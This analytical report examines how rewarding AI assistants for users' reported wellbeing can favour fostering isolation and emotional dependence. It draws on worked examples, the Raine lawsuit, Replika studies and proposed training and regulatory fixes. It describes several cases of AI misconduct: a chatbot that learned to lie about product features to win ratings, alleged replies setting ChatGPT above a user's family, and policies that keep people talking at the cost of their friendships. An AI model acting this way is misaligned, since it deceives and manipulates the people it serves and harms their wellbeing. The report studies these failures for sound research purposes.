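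Training on users' preferences could also weaken referrals for the people who need them most. The researchers asked participants to rank six possible replies to a user who discloses suicidal thoughts. Three kept the conversation going, and three offered crisis resources or a handover to a person. Participants without recent suicidal thoughts ranked the replies offering outside help 1.3 places higher on average than the others. Among those with two or more signs of serious risk, the difference was only 0.07 places. Their reluctance may be well founded, since some feared what a referral would lead to. But a reward learned from their rankings would do little to train a model to bring in another person.

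### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and his father testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September. GB News' *AI therapy boom as 41% of Britons turn to ChatGPT for counselling* summarises one of their central allegations, that ChatGPT failed to steer him toward real-world help and kept talking to him about his distress.

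The family also alleges that ChatGPT set itself above the people close to him. Shi and colleagues quote a message from the testimony in which ChatGPT told him that his brother might love him but had "only met the version of you you let him see", while ChatGPT had seen all of it and was still his friend. If the family's account is right, ChatGPT was competing with professionals and also with a brother who might have raised the alarm.

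OpenAI denies responsibility and says it has introduced new safety measures. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, it said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That answer and the family's testimony are claims by parties to the lawsuit, not court findings.

Both claims can be true. An assistant can recommend a helpline many times and, in the same conversations, tell someone that it understands him better than his family does. That assistant would pass a test that counted referrals. The case can't show how often this happens, or whether he would have confided in someone else without ChatGPT.

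## Why short measurement windows miss the loss of other supports

An assistant can comfort someone within an evening, but a neglected friendship may take months to lapse. Wellbeing scores collected over a few weeks will therefore reflect nearly all of the comfort and very little of the loss. How long a developer would have to keep measuring depends mainly on how fast friendships fade and how strongly people feel the loss.

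### A worked example

Suppose that a person's weekly wellbeing score depends on the support they get from other people and the comfort they get from an assistant, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 40 + 30 × human support + 12 × comfort from the assistant.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company is choosing between two policies for how its assistant responds to someone who is upset.

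Policy A comforts the person a little and encourages them to turn to someone they know. Comfort is 0.5, human support stays at 0.6, and the score is 40 + 18 + 6 = 64 every week. An assistant can plausibly have this kind of effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it than people who used AI for something unrelated.

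Policy B keeps the person talking until they feel better. Comfort is 1, but they turn to other people less, and their human support shrinks by 2% a week. In week t it is 0.6 × 0.98^t, so the score is

52 + 18 × 0.98^t.

| Week | Policy A | Policy B, that week | Policy B, average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| 4 | 64 | 68.6 | 69.1 |
| 8 | 64 | 67.3 | 68.5 |
| 21 | 64 | 63.8 | 66.5 |
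| 43 | 64 | 59.6 | 63.9 |
| 52 | 64 | 58.3 | 63.0 |

After four weeks, policy B is ahead by about 5 points. Its weekly score first drops below policy A's in week 21, but a developer who averages all the scores so far will not see policy A ahead until week 43, because the average still includes policy B's good early weeks. Policy A's average over the whole year is only 1 point higher, but by the end of the year the person using policy B is nearly 6 points worse off and still declining.

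In week 4, weaker support lowers the person's wellbeing by 1.4 points. No one could report a change that small on the WHO-5, because individual scores move in steps of 4 points. An average over many users can show smaller changes, but if scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a company would need about 3,200 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-point difference.

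A large company has enough users for that, but it has no suitable comparison group. The 1.4 points are the difference between the wellbeing policy B's users report and what they would report with their friendships intact, which nobody can observe. The company sees only a drop from 69.6 to 68.6 over the month. It could easily attribute this drop to novelty wearing off, since the warm models in the UK trial also lost much of their early lead.

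The crossover comes sooner if support shrinks faster.

| Support lost per week | Policy B's four-week average | Weekly score falls below 64 | Average so far falls below 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.6 | Week 41 | Week 86 |
| 2% | 69.1 | Week 21 | Week 43 |
| 5% | 67.9 | Week 8 | Week 16 |
| 10% | 65.9 | Week 4 | Week 8 |

Policy B has the better four-week average in every row. Support would have to shrink by about 16% a week to reverse that, and at that rate half of it would be gone within the four weeks.

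Measuring for longer doesn't always help. If support levelled off at 0.4, a third below where it started, policy B would settle at 40 + 12 + 12 = 64 and never fall behind. In the score, the assistant's comfort would fully make up for the lost third of support.

Policy B also scores higher over any period for someone who has very little support to lose. If human support starts at 0.1 and policy A can't raise it, policy A scores 49 while policy B never drops below 52. Policy B may be the right choice for the housebound widower, who has nobody to turn to. But if encouragement could have helped him find a Thursday visitor, policy A might have done better eventually, and a four-week score would probably not show it.

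Many reinforcement learning methods also discount later rewards, so each week's score counts for slightly less than the one before. This has much the same effect as a short window. With a discount of 5% a week, policy B's total stays ahead of policy A's however long the company keeps measuring. Policy A's total eventually overtakes policy B's only if the discount is below about 4% a week.

### How fast friendships fade

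The 2% is a guess, but research on friendship supports the idea of a gradual decline. The psychologists Sam Roberts and Robin Dunbar followed about 30 British students for 18 months as they left school for university or work. In *The costs of family and friends* (2011), they reported that students felt less close to their friends when they had less contact and did fewer things together. Their ties to relatives held up much better.

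In *Managing Relationship Decay* (2015), Roberts and Dunbar reported that putting more effort into a friendship slowed its decline. Talking more often helped most for the young women, and doing things together helped most for the young men. If that is true more widely, an assistant that suggests texting a friend may help a lonely man less than one that suggests going to a match with that friend.

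These results suggest that a man who stops contacting everyone will lose his friends well before he loses his sister. His answers to a questionnaire about family would stay reassuring for a long time. But the study was small, and its participants were at an age when most people make new friends quickly. It also measured closeness too rarely to estimate a weekly rate of decline.

Ordinary turnover in social networks is much slower than 2% a week. The Dutch sociologist Gerald Mollenhorst interviewed people twice, seven years apart, and found that about half the members of their networks had changed. Losing half in seven years is roughly 0.2% a week, and at that rate policy B's weekly score would stay ahead for about four years. Neglected friendships presumably fade faster. Mollenhorst's participants replaced most of the people they lost, which someone who confides only in an assistant may not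 do.

The worked example assumes that support starts shrinking immediately. But a friend who has heard nothing for a month may not have noticed, and would still help in a crisis. If support held steady for the first month and then fell, a four-week trial would record no loss.

Some losses are sudden. If an assistant convinces a woman in one evening that her partner is a narcissist, and she leaves him, her reported wellbeing may plunge within days. A short window could catch that drop, provided the developer connected it with the conversation.

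### Getting used to fewer friends

The example also leaves out that the feeling of loss often weakens over time. Researchers who study quality of life in illness use "response shift" for a change in the standards by which people rate themselves. A patient who once called a day with some pain a bad day may later call it a good one. Someone used to seeing friends twice a week would probably rate a month with one visit as poor, but after a year of such months, they may honestly rate the next one as normal.

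If people got used to half of the lost support, policy B's weekly score would fall below policy A's in week 55 instead of week 21. If they got used to two thirds of it, the score would never fall below policy A's, even after all their human support was gone.

People don't seem to adapt fully to losing someone close, at least not quickly. In 2003 the psychologist Richard Lucas and colleagues used a long-running German survey to follow people's life satisfaction through marriage and widowhood. After a spouse died, life satisfaction took several years on average to return to near its earlier level. But a death is sudden, and people recognise it as a loss. A friendship that lapses over two years leaves more time to adjust, and the person may not notice when it ends.

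People also get used to comfort. If the extra comfort from policy B soon lost half its effect, policy B's lead would shrink from 6 points to 3 before any loss of support, and its weekly score would fall below policy A's in week 10. Adaptation therefore hides the loss only if people get used to having fewer friends faster than they get used to the assistant. No study described so far has measured both kinds of adaptation in the same users.

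### How long researchers usually measure

Measurement windows are short because developers and researchers stop surveying people too soon, not because WHO-5 and the PHQ scales ask only about the past two weeks. If a developer gave people WHO-5 a year after they started using the assistant, the score would cover only the previous two weeks, but in the example it would still show policy B well behind.

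Recent tests of emotional-support systems have mostly been brief. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) compare their own system with five others built on language models. The researchers ran these systems for between two and eight weeks. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a scoping review, cites a two-week and a four-week trial of the therapy chatbot Woebot, both with encouraging results. In the two-week trial, Woebot reduced depressive symptoms more than a self-help e-book did.

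Quan and colleagues' trial shows how a rating can change without a loss of friends. For 14 days, 19 people told a companion about events in their lives and rated their emotions before and after its guidance. They generally felt better afterwards and rated the conversations as more helpful over time. But one participant described the replies as "validating what I really wanted to hear" and later questioned the behaviour the companion had affirmed. A reward based on the rating at the time would have counted those replies as successes.

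Effects can also grow after a trial has ended, as the gap in loneliness did in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

#### What happens to the benefits after a trial

*Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides the largest body of trial evidence on how long benefits last. It combines 32 randomized trials with 6,089 participants and reports each effect as g, roughly the difference between the treated and comparison groups in standard deviations. Positive values favour treatment.

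| Outcome | Effect at the end of treatment | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing or quality of life | 0.27 | −0.04, not significant |
| Generalized anxiety | 0.29 | 0.08, not significant |
| Stress | 0.24 | 0.09, not significant |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.29 | 0.16, significant |
| General distress | 0.33 | 0.39, significant |

In this meta-analysis, the benefit for depression shrank but did not disappear, and the benefit for distress lasted. Quan and colleagues overstate the result when they summarise it as no significant long-term effects on depression and anxiety.

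The outcomes may differ partly because researchers followed people up at different times. All the follow-ups on distress took place within eight weeks, while those on wellbeing all came later. For depression, the effect was between 0.26 and 0.30 in follow-ups of up to 16 weeks, and 0.01 in those of 17 weeks or more. The benefit appears to fade after about four months, but the short and long follow-ups came from different trials, which may have differed in other ways.

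Few of the trials could have detected such fading. Seventeen had no follow-up, seven followed people for up to eight weeks, and eight followed them for longer.

A reward that measured wellbeing only up to the end of treatment would have counted a gain from these programs that later follow-ups did not find. It would also have favoured programs that gave empathic responses, which had an effect of 0.46 on depression at the end of treatment, compared with 0.14 for those that didn't. Again, this compares different trials, so empathy may not have caused the difference.

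The meta-analysis by He and colleagues is weaker evidence about today's assistants. Their search ended in May 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and only half of the trials tested chatbots in the usual sense. Others used virtual reality to treat phobias, or an avatar that spoke like the voice a patient was hearing. More importantly, these programs ended, and the follow-ups measured what remained afterwards. A person can keep using a general-purpose assistant indefinitely, so the comfort it gives need not end. The results are evidence that short-term gains can fade, but they can't show whether continued use weakens friendships, because the meta-analysis combined results on symptoms and wellbeing, not on contact with other people.

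### What a year of observation shows

#### Four surveys over twelve months

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over a year. Every four months, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially, such as for company or advice on life decisions. They also rated how emotionally isolated they had felt and answered a broader set of questions about social connection.

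People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. On the broader measure of connection, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but heavier use did not significantly predict a later fall in connection.

A wellbeing reward that used a broad, stable scale might therefore miss a change that a single question about isolation picked up. Elizabeth Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that chatbots are more likely to cause subtle changes than to reshape a person's whole self-image. But a single question is a noisier measure, and testing several outcomes makes it more likely that one will show a link by chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

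The four-month gap shows that chatbot use came before the later isolation, but not that it caused the isolation. Someone whose health is slowly getting worse might turn to a chatbot in spring and stop going out by summer, but would have stopped going out even without the chatbot. The researchers asked about life events, and Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, lists moving home, breaking up, starting a steady relationship and becoming a parent. Gradual troubles are harder to record this way.

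Dropout adds to the uncertainty, since only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. People who became very isolated may have been less willing to continue, or more willing if the surveys were a welcome distraction.

Hedrih reports that average social use of chatbots did not change significantly over the year, which counts against the idea that most users slide steadily into dependence. In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants reported such use. Any growth in dependence would have to be concentrated in a minority or offset by other people losing interest. The same is true of the three months of ChatGPT use that Phang and colleagues followed.

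#### A year of posts after finding Replika

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Aalto University in Finland, used posts by Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika". It covered the year before and the year after each person first posted in a Replika forum, so it includes only one year of posts from after they joined.

They compared 1,984 of these people with users of forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, users of forums about voice assistants, and people who hadn't posted about AI assistants. To make the groups similar, they used each person's earlier posts to estimate how likely that person was to use Replika, and compared people with similar estimates. They then subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users. They used software trained on Reddit's mental health forums to classify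 which posts expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts.

All three kinds of expression increased among Replika users relative to every comparison group. Expressions of loneliness rose by about 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points relative to those groups, and expressions of suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4. These are small shares of a person's posts, but suicidal thoughts are serious even when rare. The results for anxiety were mixed, and one of the study's two methods showed less anxious language among Replika users than among users of voice assistants.

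In the paper, the mean difference in lonely language is 0.03 for Replika users and between −0.30 and −0.47 for the comparison groups. This appears to be the change from before to after. If so, the gap opened mainly because other people's posts became less lonely while those of Replika users stayed much the same. Replika could still have done harm if it kept people from recovering, but that is different from making them lonelier.

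The comparison can't fully correct for why people started using Replika. One post that Yuan and colleagues paraphrase comes from someone who had been losing friends and wondered whether the app would help. If a user had only just begun losing friends, matching on the previous year's posts would not capture that loss, and the user's loneliness might have grown even without Replika.

The researchers looked for Replika users in posts from January 2023 onward, a period that includes the app's removal of erotic roleplay. That change didn't affect the comparison groups, so subtracting their changes would not remove the distress it caused. Some of the distress in the posts may therefore come from losing a companion rather than from having one. Joining a Replika forum may also lead people to write about loneliness more often, because it is a common topic there.

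Posts on Reddit don't show how often someone sees their friends, so the study relies on interviews with 18 companion users for that. Their accounts were mixed. One woman said she no longer saw the need for a social circle and felt that Replika was "enough for me". She had tried to put people first, but ended up in bed chatting with Replika. One man used a chatbot to work out what to say to a friend when their conversations kept stalling. Another said his companion told him to look for more people, "but then there was no one with me."

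In HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says that companions quietly make human relationships seem more demanding and that "over time, people stop reaching out." The woman's account closely matches this description, but a sample of 18 people recruited through forums can't show how common the pattern is. The man with no one around him also needed more than encouragement to reach out.

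### Why developers can't simply wait longer

A developer could ask about wellbeing once a year and use only that answer as the reward. This would penalise policy B in the worked example, but would give the training method very little to learn from.

#### Tracing a late score to one reply

Someone who gets 20 replies a day gets about 7,300 a year. If the year-end gap of 5.7 points between the two policies were spread evenly over those replies, each would account for less than a thousandth of a point. A yearly questionnaire gives one score for all of them, while a mood question after each evening's chat gives 365 scores.

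Comparing whole policies is much easier. If the company randomly assigned people to policy A or policy B, about 200 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the 5.7-point gap at the end of the year, again assuming a standard deviation of 20 points. Random assignment would also remove most of the doubts about cause that affect the surveys and the Reddit study. But the company would learn which policy did better without learning which replies to change, and each comparison would take a year.

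Random assignment also matters more in longer studies, because social life changes for other reasons. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people, which found that they spoke fewer words aloud with each year from 2005 to 2019, a total decline of 28% before ChatGPT existed. Without random assignment, a company that saw its users talk to other people less over several years could not tell how much of the change the assistant caused.

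#### Models that don't last a year

Developers now replace or update their main models every few months. By the time a one-year score arrived, the developer would probably have retired the model the person started with. The score would reflect two or three models, and if the person had become isolated, it would be unclear which model had contributed most.

The result could still be useful if the next model behaved similarly. But a new model may differ in warmth, memory or how often it suggests calling a friend, and those are the things the company would want to learn about. A company could keep an old model running for a test group, though competitors would meanwhile release new ones based on scores from a few days or weeks.

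#### Predicting the long term from the short term

In 2019 Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed the surrogate index, which combines several short-term measures to predict a long-term outcome, so that economists don't have to wait years to measure it. They tested it on a job-training program in California, using people's employment in the first year and a half to estimate the program's effects over nine years.

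A company could use people's early answers to predict their later wellbeing. Using data from people it had already followed for a year, it would work out how their answers in the first month predicted their wellbeing scores at the end. It would then collect a month of answers from users of a new model and use them to predict those users' scores after a year.

The method assumes that the short-term measures capture every way the model affects the long-term outcome, and that the relationship between those measures and the outcome is the same for the new model as for the old one.

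A similar prediction failed in a well-known case in medicine. After a heart attack, patients with certain irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress those heartbeats. In the late 1980s a large American trial tested some of these drugs against a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but more of the patients who took them died than of those who took the placebo.

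The same error can occur with policies A and B. Suppose the company builds its index from people who used policy A. Their support was steady, so their score after a month predicted their score after a year well. For policy B, the index predicts a year-end score of about 69, but the true score is 58.3. Adding a question about human support would not be enough. Policy B's users still have 92% of their original support in week 4, and an index built from people whose support was steady would not account for later losses.

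A better index might include how quickly support is changing or how often people contact their friends. Such an index could work for comparing two finished models, but using it as a reward creates another problem. Suppose that past users who messaged their friends more often were happier a year later. An assistant trained to increase the number of messages might learn to suggest sending a quick greeting to ten people every morning. Users would send more messages, but they might not resume the long conversations that had made those friendships valuable. To find out whether messages still predicted happiness, the company would have to follow the new model's users for another year.

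## Ways to remove the incentive, and their weaknesses

A developer could change the reward so that isolating people no longer increases it. It could also keep the reward and train the assistant to follow rules about people who rely on it. Governments could require either approach. The evidence on these remedies comes mostly from simulations, graded transcripts and related fields such as gambling.

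### Adding other people to the reward

The most direct fix is to reward the assistant for users' outside support as well as their mood. The developer would ask users how many people they saw that week, whom they can confide in and whether they kept their medical appointments.

The right weight for these answers is hard to choose. In the earlier example of two policies, the one that kept people talking led by about 5 points over the first four weeks, while its users' human support averaged only 0.03 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. To cancel that lead, the developer would have to add about 174 points to the reward for each full unit of support, although a unit added only 30 points to the person's wellbeing. With so heavy a weight, a change unrelated to the assistant, such as a friend going away for two weeks, could affect the reward more than anything the assistant did.

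A minimum standard like the one Ruan and colleagues propose avoids choosing a weight. A developer could randomly assign people to the old or new model, and accept a gain in mood only if both groups saw other people equally often. This could help choose between finished models, but it wouldn't show which replies to encourage.

Users' answers can also change when their lives haven't. Suppose an assistant tells a lonely man, the evening before he fills in the Lubben scale, that three of his old colleagues would surely help if he asked. His count of friends he could call on might rise from one to four even though nobody has visited him. The assistant might be right, so a developer would struggle to tell whether it was coaching his answers or encouraging him.

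Ruan and colleagues recommend combining people's answers with records of what they do. The company could use phone logs to check whether a call took place, but it would then collect data about friends and relatives who never agreed to it. Clinics can confirm attendance, but rewarding the assistant for attendance would encourage unnecessary appointments and penalise it when someone finished therapy as planned.

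Rewarding referrals to other people would be worse, because the assistant could add "you might also ring a friend" to every reply and change nothing else. Rewarding contact with other people would penalise an assistant that helped a woman leave a violent partner and his family. A developer could also keep one measure of social support out of training and use it only to check the finished model.

### Asking for the rating later

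A person who rates a conversation as it ends has to guess how things will turn out, and the assistant can influence the guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested asking for the rating after the outcome instead. Their main test used a shopping chatbot that could see television specifications the customer couldn't. When the researchers trained it on ratings from the end of the chat, it learned to claim that televisions had a feature the customer needed, such as 8K resolution, when they didn't.

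In the other version, a language model first simulated what the customer bought and what they later discovered about it. A simulated customer then judged which of two conversations had been better. The simulator can work out the outcome without reading the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. This holds even if the simulator makes mistakes, as long as the chatbot's words don't affect those mistakes.

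The researchers then tried both versions on 200 people, who rated the chatbot twice on a five-point scale.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two versions looked equally good at the end of the chat, so a company that asked users only then would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

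After an assistant comforts someone, a simulator could describe the next six months, in which the person talks to the assistant most evenings and an old friend stops calling. A rater would then judge the first conversation with that in mind. The developer would get a simulated outcome in seconds instead of waiting months for a real one.

The simulator would need to predict how fast a neglected friendship fades, but researchers have only rough evidence on that. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences unfolding over many stages may need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

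A bigger difficulty is that *RLHS* treats the person's preferences as fixed, both in its mathematics and in its example of a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution. A man who has come to prefer life without his friends may look back on the conversations that led him there and approve of them, because hindsight corrects his predictions without restoring the standards by which he used to judge his life.

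The appeal of a warm manner faded in the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, so waiting for real ratings would shrink the reward for it. However, waiting would not have turned that reward into a penalty within the month.

### Giving no credit for changes to a person's social life

Another approach keeps the rating but gives the assistant no credit for raising it in certain ways. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call parts of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what they should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately steering them. They give political beliefs as a possible example. Friendships seem to qualify too, since few people would want a developer to decide how many friends they should have.

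An assistant's reply can affect ratings by two routes:

reply → how the person feels during the chat → rating

reply → who remains in the person's life → how the person feels later → rating

In path-specific training, the developer calculates the reward R using the social life the person would have had if the assistant had given some default reply, rather than their actual social life. If a is the actual reply, ā is the default reply and Z is the person's social life, ordinary training maximises R(a, Z(a)), while path-specific training maximises R(a, Z(ā)), so changing Z can't increase a reply's reward.

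Suppose, as before, that a chat raises an isolated user's mood by 15 points and a well-supported user's by 5. Isolating a well-supported user would increase an ordinary reward over ten chats from 50 to 150. Under the path-specific objective, the developer scores every chat as if the user still had their friends, so the reward is 50 whether or not the assistant isolates them.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts, with someone standing on the short path. The agent can push the person into the river and collect a reward of 10, or take the long way round for a reward of 1. An agent trained in the ordinary way pushes the person. If the designers calculate the reward as though the person always stays on the path, the agent takes the long way. But if the person has fallen in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

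This method removes the reward for repairing friendships along with the reward for damaging them. An assistant trained this way could comfort a widower whose friends have died, but would get no extra reward for making other users as lonely as he is. It would also get no reward for finding him company, just as the agent gets none for pulling the person out of the river. In the example of the woman who had rowed with her brother, keeping her talking would still score 18 and suggesting that she ring a friend would still score 5, because the score leaves out the friend's help, which arrives by the route the developer has cut.

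Friendships could also suffer as a side effect of replies that earn reward for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues call something delicate "stable" if such side effects are unlikely to harm it, and say their method is safe only in that case. When they applied the method to the simulated news service from the work on hidden incentives, readers' interests drifted less and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. The interests still drifted, though, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat, because the simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw. Friendships may be unstable too, since people in the trial by Zhao and colleagues saw more of others when they gave up an assistant they had used mostly for work.

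A developer also can't observe the social life that a person would have had without the assistant. Farquhar and colleagues say that ordinary experiments can't reveal these effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. The simplest shortcut they offer is to hold the delicate variable at its starting value. For an assistant, that would mean assuming that users still have the friends and family they had when they signed up. This might be accurate enough for a month, but after two years the developer would be scoring the conversations of a user whose wife had recently died as if she were still alive.

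The method would also change little for an assistant trained on single replies. It matters more if a company trains on months of use or chooses between versions based on long-term users' scores.

### What developers tell their assistants to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both have written rules on the subject. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic lists "fostering isolation" beside flattery and manipulation as things people see as corrosive. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives and not because we feel compelled. In the same passage, Anthropic also calls paternalism and moralizing disrespectful, so Claude has to avoid lecturing people about isolation as well.

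In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's Jason Wolfe, whose summary appears in *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, says the section is about avoiding "patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant". His summary includes no exception for reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, which Anthropic accepts.

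The section has "root" authority, meaning that neither users nor companies building on the model can switch it off. A user can't, for example, tell ChatGPT to disregard whether he sees his friends. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the same rank to its ban on detailed instructions for making weapons. The rule against insulting people ranks lower, so a user can ask ChatGPT to mock his appearance.

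OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. But someone still has to judge which time benefits users, and a rise in reported wellbeing would be an obvious test.

Written rules influence a model only through training, where they compete with other rewards. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay by OpenAI's then head of model behaviour, acknowledges that design decisions also generalise into unintended behaviours. A model might learn to suggest that users turn to friends in conversations that resemble its training examples, while the wellbeing reward still favoured fostering dependence in all the others.

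#### OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports how an update to GPT-5 handled people who seemed attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI wrote a guide to good and bad answers, used it in training, and measured the result in three ways.

| Measure | Compared with | Result |
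|---|---|---|
| Clinicians judged 507 answers in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired answers |
| An automated grader scored over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 before the update | 97% met the standard, up from 50% |
| OpenAI estimated the rate in real conversations | GPT-5 before the update | About 80% fewer answers falling short |

The clinicians' result deserves the most weight, although they belonged to a network that OpenAI assembled. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they reviewed. The automated grader recorded a far larger improvement, with failures falling from 50% to 3%, but it compared the update with a different model, so the two results don't contradict each other. OpenAI also used the same guide to train the model and to grade it, so the model may have learned to use phrases that the guide rewards.

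One of OpenAI's sample answers shows how hard it is to judge whether a reply fosters dependence. When a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people, the model replies that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and that the user deserves connection with others too. It also says that it is really glad the user enjoys their talks and that it can be there anytime, then asks what makes these conversations feel easier. Chen and Hiniker list both the promise to be there anytime and the closing question among habits that foster co-dependency. The answer might lead the user to think about their friends or just to send another message.

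All three measures assess only the model's words and don't record whether the person then saw anybody. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week showed signs of heightened attachment. It also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, which would fill one of the testing gaps that contributed to the GPT-4o update. Anthropic's December 2025 post focuses instead on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy.

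Tests for sycophancy might miss a model that people grow attached to. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios (*The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*, 2025) that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours, and that the company can train and test them separately. That would help if it works, but in the UK trial people grew more attached to relationship-seeking models, and an honest model can still simulate emotion and say it looks forward to tomorrow's chat.

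Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that general-purpose assistants often put building a relationship ahead of setting boundaries. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face released INTIMA, a set of 368 test messages based on posts by people with AI companions, and tried it on four models, including one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. All four reinforced companionship much more often than they kept some distance. Developers have since replaced those models, and INTIMA, like OpenAI's tests, measures only the replies, not what people do after reading them.

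### Whether reminders and referrals help

OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long sessions, but its October 2025 post reports no results for them. Gambling companies have used similar messages for years. In 2014, Michael Auer, Doris Malischnig and Mark Griffiths reported on an online slot machine that began showing players a message after 1,000 games in a row. About nine times as many players stopped at that point as before, but this was still only about 1% of those who saw the message.

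A reminder tied to long sessions would also miss most of the relevant use. Most participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial talked for only a few minutes a day, so few would have seen a reminder that appears after two or three hours.

As described earlier, referrals have a mixed record. The NHS chatbot may have done better than general-purpose assistants because it arranged the next step itself instead of recommending one. An assistant could help someone choose a friend to contact, write the first message and settle on a time, and then stop.

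A badly timed referral could also hurt. Someone who has just disclosed something shameful may feel rejected if the assistant says they should tell somebody else. Trials could measure this fairly easily by randomly varying when the assistant makes the suggestion and asking people a week later whom they had talked to.

### What the law requires

China has gone furthest toward regulating dependence directly. Its rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 barred providers from designing services to replace social interaction or induce dependence. It also required providers to assess users' dependence, step in when users showed signs of addiction, and remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. The final wording may differ from the draft.

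A ban on design goals would not cover displacement that nobody intended, because the company could truthfully say that its goal was to make users feel better. The draft's duty to assess dependence is more promising because it concerns what happens to users. But it would require a company to monitor users' emotional lives closely, which many users would hate.

The draft covered services that simulate human personality and interact with people emotionally. This definition could include a general-purpose assistant when it consoles someone, depending on how regulators interpret it.

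California's Senate Bill 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If companies know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. The law does not require companies to address dependence or the replacement of human contact. An earlier version would have made them act against unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

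The California law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. ChatGPT and Claude arguably fit the definition, since people use them for more than these purposes. Shi and colleagues call the definition reasonably broad, but want the law to say explicitly that it covers general-purpose assistants.

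#### Regulating the course of use

Shi and colleagues' main criticism is that laws like California's look at one session at a time. A person could have two hundred harmless conversations and end up with nobody else to talk to. They therefore propose rules about how people's use develops:

- Companies would warn new users that emotional support from AI may change whom they turn to, and notify them when a practical conversation becomes an emotional one.
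- They would stop tying emotional conversations to engagement measures such as time spent and return visits.
- Assistants would periodically suggest sharing a worry with a friend, relative or professional, and would carry over only a limited memory of emotional conversations.
- Large companies would publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes with loneliness or less human contact.

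The notices could often be wrong. If 30 of every 1,000 conversations involved emotional support, a classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would send 27 correct notices and about 49 mistaken ones. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in its own monitoring, where it accepts false alarms in order to catch most of the rare cases. People who kept seeing the notice during unrelated tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, would soon learn to ignore it.

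A rule separating emotional support from engagement measures would not cover rewards based on wellbeing. A company could comply by training on mood scores instead of visit counts, and the assistant would still have an incentive to foster dependence. The rule would need to cover any reward that the assistant can increase by becoming someone's main source of comfort.

The UK trial gives little support for limiting an assistant's memory, because memory made little difference there. An assistant that forgets each conversation also can't notice when a man who used to mention his sister every week stops mentioning her. To track how someone's life changes, the assistant or the company has to remember something about it.

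The audits may be the most useful proposal, although a correlation between heavy use and loneliness would not show which came first. Companies already assign users at random to different versions of their products. An auditor with access to those comparisons could check whether users of one version saw less of other people, and publish the result.

### People who have nobody else

The main objection to these remedies is that they could take comfort away from the people who have the least of it. A reader's comment on *AI craziness mitigation efforts* responds to an instruction for Claude not to let users develop "emotional attachment to, dependence on, or inappropriate familiarity with" it. That instruction is stricter than the constitution, which lets Claude provide emotional support. The commenter argues that such a rule is worst for users without any other relationships, who would lose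 their only conversation of the day so that a company could protect itself from blame.

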